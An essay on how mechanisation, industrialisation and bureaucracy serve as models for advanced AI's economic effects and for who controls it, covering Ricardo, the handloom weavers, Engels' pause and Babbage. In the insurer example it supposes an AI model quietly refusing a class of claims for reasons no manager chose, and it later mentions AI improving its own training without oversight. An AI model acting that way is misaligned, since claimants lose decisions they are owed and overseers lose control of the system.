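# Mechanisation, industrialisation and bureaucracy as models for advanced AI, and who they suggest will control it

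## How past technologies are used to predict what AI will do

Economists, historians and policy researchers often reason about artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with three earlier changes in how people worked. Mechanisation transferred particular tasks from workers to machines. Industrialisation shifted whole economies to powered production, large firms and wage labour. Bureaucracy organised administration under a hierarchy of officials who apply written rules and categories to cases. Most of this reasoning concerns advanced AI, meaning systems able to do a large share of the cognitive work that people are now paid to do, whether or not they match people at everything.

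Different comparisons lead to different predictions about who would be in charge if AI did much of today's office work. Someone who compares AI to the power loom will expect employers to be in charge. The loom let mill owners make cloth without the skill of handloom weavers, and owners who no longer need a skill have little reason to bargain with the people who have it. Someone who compares AI to electricity will instead expect power to go to the firms that adopt AI well, since factories could buy current from outside and gained most when they rearranged their work around it. Someone who compares AI to a government ministry may doubt that anyone would be in charge, because rules, files and categories determine most of a minister's decisions before the minister signs them.

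RAND, an American research institute, observes that people already use answers to the question "what is AI like?" to justify proposals for governing it. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the main disputes over AI's future are disagreements about the history of technological change, and only secondarily about the technology.

Writers disagree partly because the three models apply at different scales. Mechanisation concerns tasks, such as weaving cloth or checking an invoice. Industrialisation concerns whole economies, including where people live, what they earn and which classes can press demands on a government. Bureaucracy concerns decisions, such as who receives a pension or a building permit, and some writers regard bureaucracy itself as an artificial intelligence. A finding at one scale may not apply at another. For example, a machine can take over a task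 while total employment grows, and a country can get much richer without changing how its officials decide cases.

AI systems in 2026 already do some office work, but unevenly. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it rated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tests are unreliable beyond that point. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors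 rejected both results.

### Four senses of control

"In charge" can mean at least four things. An insurer that rents an AI system to handle claims makes a convenient example.

| Sense of control | What the holder can do | Who has it at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Hold the technology and exclude others from it | The AI company that trained the model |
| Workplace command | Decide how people carry out work with the technology | The insurer's managers |
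| State power | Direct the government that uses or regulates the technology | The ministers and legislators behind insurance law |
| Human direction | Steer the system effectively, whoever holds the legal rights | Perhaps the managers, perhaps nobody |

The AI company can cut off the insurer's access to the model tomorrow, but the insurer's managers alone decide which claims a human adjuster sees, even though they only have a contract to use the model. Suppose the model begins to refuse a certain kind of claim for reasons that no manager chose and no one has noticed. The AI company would still own the model and the managers would still run the workplace, but no human would be directing the decisions, at least for those claims.

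People have long lost control of things they still legally owned. A government can face a coup, for example, even if it owns every tank in the country. Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, compares the difficulty of controlling advanced AI with the difficulty of controlling corporations, armies and political parties, which societies have only partly solved.

Once the different senses of control are separated, the three answers to the opening question conflict less than they seemed to. The power loom example is mainly about workplace command, and the ministry example is mainly about human direction. The mill owner had both ownership and command because he had bought the looms. An insurer that rents its model has only command, and anyone who uses the mill owner's position to predict the insurer's has to account for that difference.

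### How an argument from history works

An analogical argument starts from a past episode, called the source case. Its author identifies a mechanism that produced the outcome in that case and that AI shares, then uses it to predict what AI will do. A careful author also looks for a relevant difference, which is anything about AI that might stop the mechanism from working as it did before.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology since 1945. In both, the same knowledge serves peaceful and military ends, and some failures cannot be undone. A natural prediction is that states will take close control of AI through treaties and export rules, as they did with the bomb. But fission requires rare materials and complex plant, whereas people can easily copy an AI model once someone releases its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Makrehchi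 thinks treaties may therefore be too slow. The difference also weakens the prediction about state control, since scarce material did much to keep the bomb in so few hands.

Many comparisons between AI and past technologies don't explain why the same effect should recur. Makrehchi lists parallels between AI and the Industrial Revolution, some of which support few predictions, such as that railway timetables changed people's habits and conversational software is changing them again. Another parallel is more useful because it includes a cause. Factories spread the fixed cost of machinery over large volumes, which made each unit cheaper, and an AI developer likewise spreads the cost of training over many uses. From this one can predict falling prices and an advantage for large producers, and later check whether either came about.

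Superficial similarities between technologies can mislead. "AI is the new electricity", for example, might refer to the light bulb or to the dynamo, the generator that turns mechanical energy into current. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses these two inventions to distinguish two economic effects. The light bulb improved visibility at work and reduced accidents, and output per hour grew faster while employers were installing it. Once nearly every workplace had electric light, output per hour stayed at its new, higher level, but its growth returned to the old rate.

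The dynamo, with wires and motors, replaced the belts that had carried power from a steam engine to the machines. This saved energy, a gain like the light bulb's. It also let firms lay out their factories differently, which brought further gains, so its effect on growth could last much longer. Both inventions used electricity, but their effects differed because only the dynamo led to further invention on this scale. An AI system resembles the dynamo if it leads a firm to rebuild its dealings with customers, and the bulb if it only helps a clerk draft the same letters faster.

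Baily and colleagues add the compound microscope, an invention that made research more productive. They find signs that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, also does this to some extent. If so, its effect on growth could persist, because it would make further improvements easier to find.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists call the dynamo a general-purpose technology: a technology that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The three criteria go back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. Their name for the last criterion is "innovational complementarities". Users of the technology invent things that make it more valuable, and each improvement in it makes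 their inventing more worthwhile. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT in the names of OpenAI's models.)

*AI and the Economy* (2026) says AI meets all three criteria, citing its use in nearly every sector, steady gains from computing power, algorithms and data, and new products in fields from medicine to transport. Baily and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with more evidence. They cite an American survey in which 40% of respondents aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Their examples of further inventions are programming assistants, software that turns a doctor's conversation into clinical notes, and a tool that helps control-room operators balance an electricity grid.

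The doubts start with measurement, because whether AI counts as pervasive depends partly on how a survey defines its use. Baily and colleagues compare a US Census survey, in which roughly 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025, with a 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 72% did. Most of the gap comes from who answered and what the surveyors asked. McKinsey's respondents were mainly large corporations, and it asked about use in any business function, including marketing. The Census Bureau asked a representative sample whether they had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks.

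*An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) goes further, concluding that the concept does not capture AI well because engineers can embed AI in almost any other technology, which leaves it without a clear boundary. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) propose treating AI instead as a "large technical system", a term historians of technology use for things like electricity grids, whose parts work only together.

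The improvement criterion also needs qualifying. Baily and colleagues point out that productivity has not risen if a model performs better only because its developer spent more on computing. It rises when the same inputs yield more. The evidence on further invention is weaker still. Earlier forms of machine learning spread first among internet companies, which had the least reorganising to do, so their experience is little help in predicting how a hospital or a bank will fare.

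Perez (2024), an economist known for her work on technological revolutions, argues that AI is revolutionary but belongs to the larger revolution that began with microprocessors and computers and continued with the internet. On her view, the computer is the closest precedent for AI, and steam is a distant one. Baily and colleagues allow for a more modest version of this view, in which generative AI may matter no more than the earlier advances in computing that the long-run growth trend already includes.

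"General-purpose technology" seems a fair working description of AI, though the criterion that matters most economically, further invention by users, is also the one that can be confirmed only with time. The label is a poor guide to how large AI's effects will be, because the category is broad enough to include AI whatever it turns out to be. Baily and colleagues adapt a list of sixteen general-purpose technologies that runs from the domestication of plants through the three-masted ship to lean production, a style of factory management.

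### One more such technology, or a change of era

In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the digital computer. The history of such technologies suggests that AI will bring broad economic, military and political changes, but that frictions will make them gradual and uneven across places. He also argues that AI could become a "revolutionary technology", which would ultimately require it to replace human labour in most domains. The closest analogues would then be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, the change from hunting and gathering to farming and settled life.

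The first possibility requires people to remain necessary to most production even as their work changes. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) describe such a future, in which new work emerges that nobody can yet imagine and the hard part is moving from old jobs to new ones. They also describe a scenario in which cheaper and more capable machines remove the economic value of human expertise, and they expect some of both.

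AI could still have large effects under the first possibility. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on *AI as Normal Technology*, quotes that paper's definition of "normal", which includes electricity and the internet. *AI as Normal Technology* disputes how fast AI's effects will arrive, and history gives it some support. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam and electricity had large effects on productivity only after substantial delays. But *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) argues that farming and manufacturing changed one sector and region at a time, while AI is reaching almost every industry at once over existing networks. Access to AI has spread this way, but that does not show that firms have reorganised around it. Even if AI spread very fast, it would remain in Garfinkel's first class for as long as employers still needed people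 for most work.

The second possibility requires a break in the trend of human history. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) call the agricultural and industrial revolutions "production revolutions". They rank these above technologies such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, which greatly changed daily life but did not, on their own, alter civilisation as much. Their evidence includes long-run data on world output and war-making capacity, both of which turn sharply upward with industrialisation. They also put technologies with an extreme effect on one narrow domain in a separate category. Nuclear weapons, for example, permanently changed relations between great powers, but few people would call them general-purpose.

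The Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions match the scale of the change AI might bring in the second possibility, but not its mechanism. Farms and mills needed workers, so both revolutions left human labour in demand, whereas AI would reach their scale by removing that demand. Dafoe makes a related point that technology's net effect over the last two centuries favoured workers and liberal institutions, but that this arguably depended on how far the new machines needed them, which may not continue. The Neolithic comparison can therefore convey how large a change might be, but it offers little help in predicting who would hold power afterwards.

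The same weakness limits the reassurance that some writers take from history. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, notes that two centuries of great technological advances brought no widespread job losses. It accepts that this record is much less comforting if AI is unlike anything before, but holds that the evidence does not show that it is. That may well be right about AI so far, but the record is reassuring only while people remain hard to replace. Knowing that AI's impact could be large is also not enough to decide what to do. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) grants that the impact may rival that of the agricultural or industrial revolutions, then asks what this means for people's choices today and argues for "measured skepticism".

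Makrehchi suggests signs that could help distinguish a familiar transition from a rupture. AI is following the older pattern if labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, but probably not if it overwhelms them within months. Evidence that AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight would also suggest a rupture. The 2026 findings on coding and research fall short of that. By Anthropic's figure, machines write most of one company's new code, which is far from running its research unsupervised. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, it still took human researchers to see that the results were not good enough.

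## Mechanisation and wages: the case of the handloom weavers

The best-known example of a machine destroying the value of a skill comes from the British cotton industry, which mechanised spinning before weaving. Weavers gained from the first change but lost heavily from the second, so the industry offers both a hopeful and a bleak precedent for AI.

Spinning turns raw cotton into yarn, and weaving turns yarn into cloth. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780. A larger version needed 1,000 hours by about 1790, and power-assisted mules needed 300 by about 1795.

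Weavers still had to turn all this cheap yarn into cloth on handlooms. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, and a family could do it at home, so thousands of people became weavers, including many former spinners. In their best years, from about 1780 to 1800, they reportedly worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings. Cotton grew from about 1% of British GDP in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% thirty years later.

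The power loom then took over weaving itself. Acemoglu and Johnson give these figures for its spread and for the weavers' numbers and pay, in old pence (240 to the pound):

| | 1806 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms in Britain | Almost none | 14,150 | At least 100,000 |
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | 200,000–250,000 |
| A weaver's weekly pay | 240d | 99d | 75d |

In 1806 weavers earned about twice as much as workers in the cotton factories, and by 1820 they earned less. Their real wages, meaning what the money could buy, more than halved in those fourteen years. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers who gave evidence wanted help from Parliament and had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for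 them described the same decline.

The power loom cannot explain all of the fall. Average pay across the cotton industry dropped from 200d a week in 1806 to 150d in 1815, and since factory pay hardly changed, the weavers bore nearly all of the loss. But Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, and in the first decade of the century they were hardly faster than handlooms. Crowding in the trade was probably part of the cause. The number of handloom weavers had roughly doubled since 1788, because cheap yarn had made weaving attractive and almost anyone could take it up. The power loom's effect is much clearer by the mid-1820s, when one boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

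Weavers stayed in the trade long after their pay collapsed. Some disliked factory discipline enough to accept lower earnings at home, but most had few alternatives. In 1820, cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, many of them women and children, and no other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to absorb a couple of hundred thousand people. Weavers could not go back to spinning either, because machines already did most of it.

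### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, at first believed that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, and said so in the House of Commons in 1819. He reasoned that an employer who needed fewer workers to make stockings would still have the capital that used to pay them, and would use it to make something else, hiring as many people as before. Workers would earn the same wages, and goods would be cheaper.

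Ricardo withdrew this opinion in 1821, in a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he imagines a capitalist who pays £13,000 a year in wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, and the capitalist keeps the £2,000 difference as profit. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods, which leaves £5,500 to pay wages the following year.

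The capitalist's profit has not changed, but the money available for wages has fallen by more than half. Ricardo had assumed that whatever raised the income of capitalists and landlords would also raise the country's total output. He now saw that one could rise while the other fell. An employer deciding whether to buy a machine considers only the profit. Ricardo therefore concluded that workers were right to think machinery often harmed them.

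He qualified this argument by saying that inventions usually arrive gradually, and that cheaper goods let capitalists save more, which eventually pays for more hiring. He also opposed government attempts to discourage machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

The economist J. R. McCulloch continued to defend the older view. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) recounts his 1821 argument that machines lower prices, which increases demand, and producers then take workers back on to meet it. Spinning had largely followed this pattern, with weaving as the trade that expanded. When the power loom came, no neighbouring trade could expand in the same way to take on the weavers. Clothing was also a small part of household spending, so cheaper cloth left households little extra to spend elsewhere.

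Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers' distress changed Ricardo's mind. From 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, as the weavers' protests were peaking. The writer John Barton had put a similar theoretical argument to him in 1817 and Ricardo had rejected it, which suggests that events rather than theory persuaded him. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial, since Ricardo's chapter uses a hypothetical employer and doesn't mention power looms.

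### How output can rise while wages fall

Ricardo's example depends on an old theory in which employers pay this year's wages out of goods saved from last year. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's modern model reaches a similar conclusion without that theory. It treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either a person or a machine.

In the simplest version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, every task takes an equal slice of total spending. Suppose people do a fraction *s* of the tasks and machines do the rest. With *L* workers and *K* machines, each spread evenly over their own tasks, output *Y* is

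Y = A × (K / (1 − s))¹⁻ˢ × (L / s)ˢ

where *A* stands for the general level of productivity. One more worker adds *s* × *Y*/*L* to output, and if employers compete for workers they will pay that amount. The fraction *s* is then also the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital. This gives a short equation:

**wage = labour share × output per worker**

Automation affects both terms on the right. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine is cheaper, which raises output per worker. But people then do fewer of the tasks, which lowers the labour share. New tasks raise the labour share. These are kinds of work that did not exist before the technology and in which people have an advantage over machines, such as much of the design, repair and clerical work that later factories needed.

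In an economy where output per worker is £100 and the labour share is 0.70, the wage is £70. If automation cuts the share to 0.60, output per worker has to rise by more than 16.7%, to above £116.67, for the wage to exceed £70. If output per worker rises by only 10%, to £110, the wage falls to £66, a loss of about 6%. But if new tasks bring the share back up to 0.65 while output per worker stays at £110, the wage is £71.50, slightly more than at the start.

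A machine that is only a little better than the worker it replaces is therefore worse for wages than one that is much better. It takes over as many tasks, but saves too little to raise output much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". An example would be an AI system that handles customer complaints about as well as a clerk, at slightly lower cost.

The equation gives an average for a whole economy in which people can change jobs. Wages in a single trade can fall much further, as the weavers' did, when its workers cannot move to other work. Economic historians disagree about whether the average British worker also became worse off.

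### The dispute over "Engels' pause"

Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's collaborator, described the workers of Manchester in the 1840s. The IMF (2025) retells his account of handloom weavers who worked 18 hours a day and barely survived. Engels thought factory owners were growing rich on the poverty of workers in general. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) gave that name to the decades when, by his figures, wages barely rose while output grew. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

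In Allen's explanation, new technology after 1800 created a large demand for capital, including machines and the houses and streets of growing cities. Capital was scarce, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved and invested part of these profits, and by about 1850 there was enough capital for wages to grow along with output, which ended the pause. The task model does not guarantee such a recovery, because more saving does not by itself give people new tasks to do.

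In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Nicholas Crafts, whose earlier estimates of British growth Allen had used, disputed Allen's figures. He recalculated the growth of output per worker by Allen's method and got 39%, not 46%. His more important correction concerns prices. The labour share is total wages divided by total output, so comparing wage growth with output growth shows how the share changed only if both use the same prices. Allen had adjusted wages by the prices of what workers bought, mostly food, and output by the prices of what Britain produced. Because cotton goods were rapidly becoming cheaper, the prices of what Britain produced fell relative to the prices of what workers bought.

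Most of the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in wages disappeared when Crafts used the same prices to adjust both for inflation. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 44% and wages by 40%. Wages rose by only 27% when measured by what workers could buy, so the gap partly reflects the difference between the prices of the food British workers ate and the goods British factories made.

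The two historians therefore disagree about who received the gains. Both put labour's share of national income at 55.8% in 1800. Allen estimates that it had fallen to 44.4% by 1860, while Crafts estimates that it had risen to 60.2%. Crafts agrees that profits' share rose sharply, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860. But he finds that it grew at the expense of landowners' rents, which fell from 21.8% to 8.5%, and that labour's share hardly changed between 1770 and 1860.

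Crafts also argues that there was too little steam power in use to hold wages down. Before 1830 it added at most about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. By the time steam had large effects, wages were rising too.

Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, almost four times the 12% that Allen quoted. Acemoglu and Johnson defend Allen's choice of price index and conclude that average real wages rose little, if at all, until well into the 1820s. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen argues that the average real wage was flat from 1770 to 1840 while inequality rose, and finds the same combination after 1970.

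Crafts is more convincing than Allen on the labour share. He keeps Allen's own series for workers' earnings, so his result does not depend on an optimistic view of wages, and he uses estimates of output and prices that did not exist when Allen wrote. This does not mean that workers did well. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, point out that workers' modest gains came with longer hours and a higher risk of death in the cities.

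Population growth also kept wages down. It rose from 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% in the following half-century. Crafts calculates that if wages had responded to population growth as they had earlier, the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. When Allen removed population growth from his model, the pause in wage growth disappeared as well. Rich countries today have no comparable surge in population, so the period is a poor guide to their average wages under AI. But copies of an AI system could have a similar effect by adding to the supply of cognitive work, though running them requires data centres.

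This dispute is partly political because Engels' pause has become a common argument for caution about AI. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) calls the pessimistic story "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". The story is certainly contested as a claim about average wages, but even Crafts, who rejects the industrial revolution as a precedent for a collapse in labour's share, describes the effect of mechanisation on some workers as devastating. His main example is the weavers, of whom only 43,000 remained by 1850.

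### If machines did every task

Ricardo took his new argument to its limit in a private letter of June 1821, writing that if machinery could do all the work that people then did, "there would be no demand for labor". He did not go this far in his published chapter, where he assumed that people would always have to make and operate the machines, so he thought a country that kept its capital at home would always need some workers. A machine that could build and run other machines would make that assumption false.

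In the task model, labour's share of income falls to zero in the limit. Nobody would pay a person more than a machine would cost to do the same work, so the most anyone could earn by working would fall as machines became cheaper.

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, compared workers in this position with horses. Tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming, and in the early 1980s Leontief expected computers to do the same to the role of people in production. Working for less hay would not have kept horses employed for long, because the value of their work eventually fell below the cost of feeding them. In Ricardo's chapter, horses are instead the new machine that replaces workers. A farmer finds that the food of fifty men would support horses that yield him more, so he dismisses the men.

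One reply to Leontief relies on comparative advantage, the principle that producers should specialise in the work for which they give up the least other output. If an hour of computing produces ten contracts or two medical diagnoses, and an hour of a person's work produces one of either, the AI system is better at both. But using it for one diagnosis means giving up five contracts, whereas a person gives up only one. As long as computing is scarce, it makes sense to leave the diagnoses to people.

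Comparative advantage shows that people could still find work, but not that they would earn enough to live on. If computing costs £2 an hour and a machine makes two diagnoses in that time, each diagnosis costs £1, so a person who makes one an hour can earn at most £1 an hour. Horses also had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but most of them were still replaced by machines.

A stronger reply is that machines may never do every task. Some customers will want a human nurse or teacher however good the alternative is, and Ricardo himself expected richer capitalists and landlords to hire more servants. Even a small share of tasks left to people could make a large difference to wages. In the earlier example, output per worker was £100 and the wage was £70. If the labour share fell to 0.10 but output per worker rose tenfold, the wage would be £100. Workers could therefore be better off than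 before under almost complete automation, even if complete automation could leave them with no wage.

Unlike horses, people can also own machines and vote. Either could give them an income that did not depend on work, but neither would restore demand for their labour. Leontief's comparison is therefore a sound warning about wages if machines can do all the work people do, but a much weaker prediction of how people would live.

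### The evidence on AI and jobs in 2026

The clearest sign so far that AI affects employment concerns people at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026), an update of the Stanford study known as "Canaries", finds that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. A job counts as exposed if AI systems can do many of its tasks. The paper does not find that AI has put large numbers of people out of work across the workforce as a whole.

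This seems to differ from the experience of the weavers, whose numbers kept rising while their pay collapsed. In 1820, employment figures alone would have made the trade look healthy. The difference may lie in how employers pay people. Merchants paid weavers by the piece and could offer less for each one as the market fell, whereas firms today rarely cut the salaries of existing staff and find it easier to stop recruiting. The same fall in demand could therefore have lowered pay for the weavers but reduce the hiring of beginners today. So the absence of widespread job losses does not settle whether AI resembles the spinning machine or the power loom. Data on pay, especially for freelancers, would be a better test.

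The two cases also differ in who loses. Factory owners used the power loom to replace experienced men with women and children, who had less skill and accepted lower wages, so experience lost value. In the Stanford figures, the shortfall is among people with little experience. One plausible reason is that AI systems can already do much of the work that firms give junior staff, such as first drafts and simple programs, but someone with experience still has to judge the result. If so, checking AI's work is like handloom weaving in 1790, a task that became more valuable because machines had made the step before it cheaper. Checking could lose its value just as quickly if AI systems learned to do it too.

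Remote work is a rival explanation for the gap. Jobs that AI systems can do are mostly done at a screen, and many of those can be done from home. New recruits learn a lot by sitting near colleagues, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. These firms might have hired fewer beginners in these occupations even without ChatGPT.

If remote work caused the decline, young people should also be losing ground in jobs that people do from home but AI cannot do, and the decline should have begun with the move to home working in 2020. If AI caused it, the gap should also appear in exposed jobs that people do in an office, and it should widen as AI improves. Both could be true, so until researchers can separate the two, the 19% is better read as an upper estimate of AI's effect on this group's employment than as a measurement of it.

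### Who gains

On this account, the owners of the new machines gain first. Cotton manufacturers made large profits while their workers' pay fell, and because the machines stood in factories, the owners decided who could use them. Hand spinners anticipated this in 1780, when they told a parliamentary committee that the small spinning machines called jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor", while the rich generally held the larger patented ones. Even a weaver who owned his loom outright could lose nearly all the income it brought him once a better machine existed.

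Inventors did not always share in the profits. Richard Arkwright became very rich from his spinning machinery, but Crompton, whose mule did much to make yarn cheaper, died poor. Ricardo expected that even successful inventors would keep their extra profits only for a time. Once competitors had the same machine, they would push the price down to the cost of production, and the first owner would benefit only from being able to buy cheaper goods. How much the owners of AI systems gain will similarly depend on how many of them compete.

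Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from technology when it creates new tasks for them and when they have enough power to claim part of the proceeds. They say new tasks became widespread in Britain after about 1850, with the railways and heavy industry. Crafts dates them earlier, because the lower-middle class, which included many of the new occupations, grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Even if he is right, a clerk's job created in the 1840s did little to help a weaver who had lost his living in 1820.

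The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, published in May 2026, applies the same two conditions to AI. Firms that use AI mainly to automate work could reduce the demand for workers, while firms that use it to extend what workers can do are more likely to raise pay. The second condition matters because a highly productive worker may still have to accept low pay. In 1820 weavers could not legally bargain collectively, and fewer than one in ten British men could vote for the Parliament that the weavers petitioned for help.

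## Mechanisation and the employer's command of work

Handloom weavers lost control of their working day as well as most of their income. At home they had decided when to work and how hard. The historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), described weaving families who worked together, talked and sang at the loom, and ate when they chose. Acemoglu and Johnson compare some handloom weavers to independent businesspeople, because they sold cloth rather than their labour. In the factory, workers were called "hands", and the owner set their hours and pace.

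An employer can take command of work before introducing any machines, by splitting a craft into steps and hiring the cheapest adequate worker for each. The employer can then mechanise the steps one at a time.

### Babbage's principle

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that dividing work makes people faster. Charles Babbage, a mathematician who designed early calculating machines, added in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that it can also cut the wage bill, even if no one works faster. He reasoned that someone who does a whole job must be skilled enough for its hardest step and will expect skilled pay even during the easiest. An employer who divides the job can pay for just the skill each step needs.

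Suppose a product takes 2 hours of skilled work and 8 hours of simple work. If one craftsman does everything at £10 an hour, labour costs £100. If the craftsman does only the skilled work and someone else does the simple work at £2 an hour, labour costs (2 × £10) + (8 × £2) = £36. The £64 saving comes entirely from the 8 simple hours, each of which costs £8 less.

Babbage's example was pin-making. Ten people spent a total of 7.7 hours on a pound of pins, and their labour cost just under 13 pence. The best paid was the man who coated the pins with tin, at 6 shillings (72 pence) a day, while a boy who twisted wire for the heads earned 4½ pence. More than half of the time went on fixing the heads, which women did for 15 pence a day. If the man who did the tinning had made the pins alone, at the same speed, the labour would have cost about 46 pence. Babbage put this at 3.75 times the actual cost,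 though his figures give about 3.6.

Babbage presented the division of labour as a matter of cost, but it also affects how much workers and employers depend on each other. A craftsman who can make a whole pin can leave and sell pins, but a woman who only fixes heads cannot, and her employer can easily replace her. A parliamentary committee heard that watchmaking had 102 separate branches and that an apprentice learned only his master's. Only the finisher, who put the parts together, could work in another branch. Dividing work also takes a lot of capital and a large market, so workers who disliked the arrangement could seldom set up a rival business.

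Once a job has been divided into simple steps with known costs, an employer can see which steps a machine might do. Babbage described an American pin-making machine that cut the wire, sharpened it on two grinding wheels and punched a head on the end. But dividing the work also lets the employer use cheaper labour for the simple steps, which weakens the case for buying a machine. In the £36 example, a machine for those steps has to cost less than £16 per product, whereas it could cost up to £80 if it replaced the same 8 hours of a craftsman's time. An employer who has already divided the work may therefore wait a long time before mechanising it.

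### Manufacturing logarithms

Babbage's best evidence that mental work could be divided in the same way came from revolutionary France. In the 1790s the engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous mathematical tables for the new decimal system of measurement, including the logarithms of the numbers up to 200,000. (Logarithms let people multiply large numbers by adding.) Even with three or four skilled assistants, he would not have lived long enough to finish. He said he came across Smith's chapter on pin-making by chance and decided to manufacture logarithms like pins.

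Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew mathematics well turned these into starting numbers and instructions, and later checked the results. The rest, called "computers" like others who calculated for a living, only added and subtracted. Babbage put their number at 60 to 80, though surviving salary records suggest no more than about 25 at a time. Most knew no arithmetic beyond what the job required, and they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more.

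Addition and subtraction were enough because of the method of differences, which Babbage explained using square numbers. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 rise by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each increase is 2 more than the one before. To find the next square, a computer adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36, without multiplying 6 by 6. Logarithms are less regular, but the method is accurate enough over short stretches if someone keeps supplying new starting numbers.

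Babbage concluded that a machine could replace everyone who did the adding, and designed his Difference Engine to do so, but completed only part of it. Calculating machines took another century to become common in this work, and Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, shows that employers reorganised the work of human computers long before then.

Her main example is Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables for navigators. In the late eighteenth century its computers worked at home all over the country, each calculating a whole month's tables from written instructions. In 1831 the government moved the work to an office in London, which still had no calculating machines. William Dunkin, a former miner from Cornwall, was the only home worker who moved there, and for the rest of his life he regretted losing his independence.

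When machines arrived around 1930, the superintendent, Leslie Comrie, replaced well-paid human computers, many of whom worked from home, with cheaper staff, mostly unmarried women, who needed closer supervision. Before, he could ask one man to calculate the moon's transits and receive the finished tables four or five months later. With the machines, six or seven people did the job from 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and preparing the work took 20 to 30% of the total effort. The new methods were at least 20% cheaper overall, although one machine Comrie wanted to rent would have cost £607 in its first year, including wages, for calculations that cost £500 by the old method.

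Daston emphasizes the people who broke the mathematics into steps, and later supervisors like Comrie, because the machines could not run without their planning. As a French railway accountant of the period put it, "First organize, then mechanize". Still, calculation did not require strict discipline. Human computers for the American version of the almanac could work more or less where and when they liked, and one of them, who stayed up late smoking cigars, did a year's work in two or three months.

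Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher, extends this history to AI. In the conclusion of *The Eye of the Master* (2023), which e-flux republished, he argues that work has to become mechanical before a machine can replace it, so the division of labour provides the design for the machine. He traces machine learning to the statistics that psychologists developed to measure mental skills. Frank Rosenblatt drew on those statistics for the perceptron, an early neural network he built in the 1950s. According to a review in the International Labour Review (2026), Pasquinelli also gives the example of Alan Turing dividing computing tasks among masters, servants and girls.

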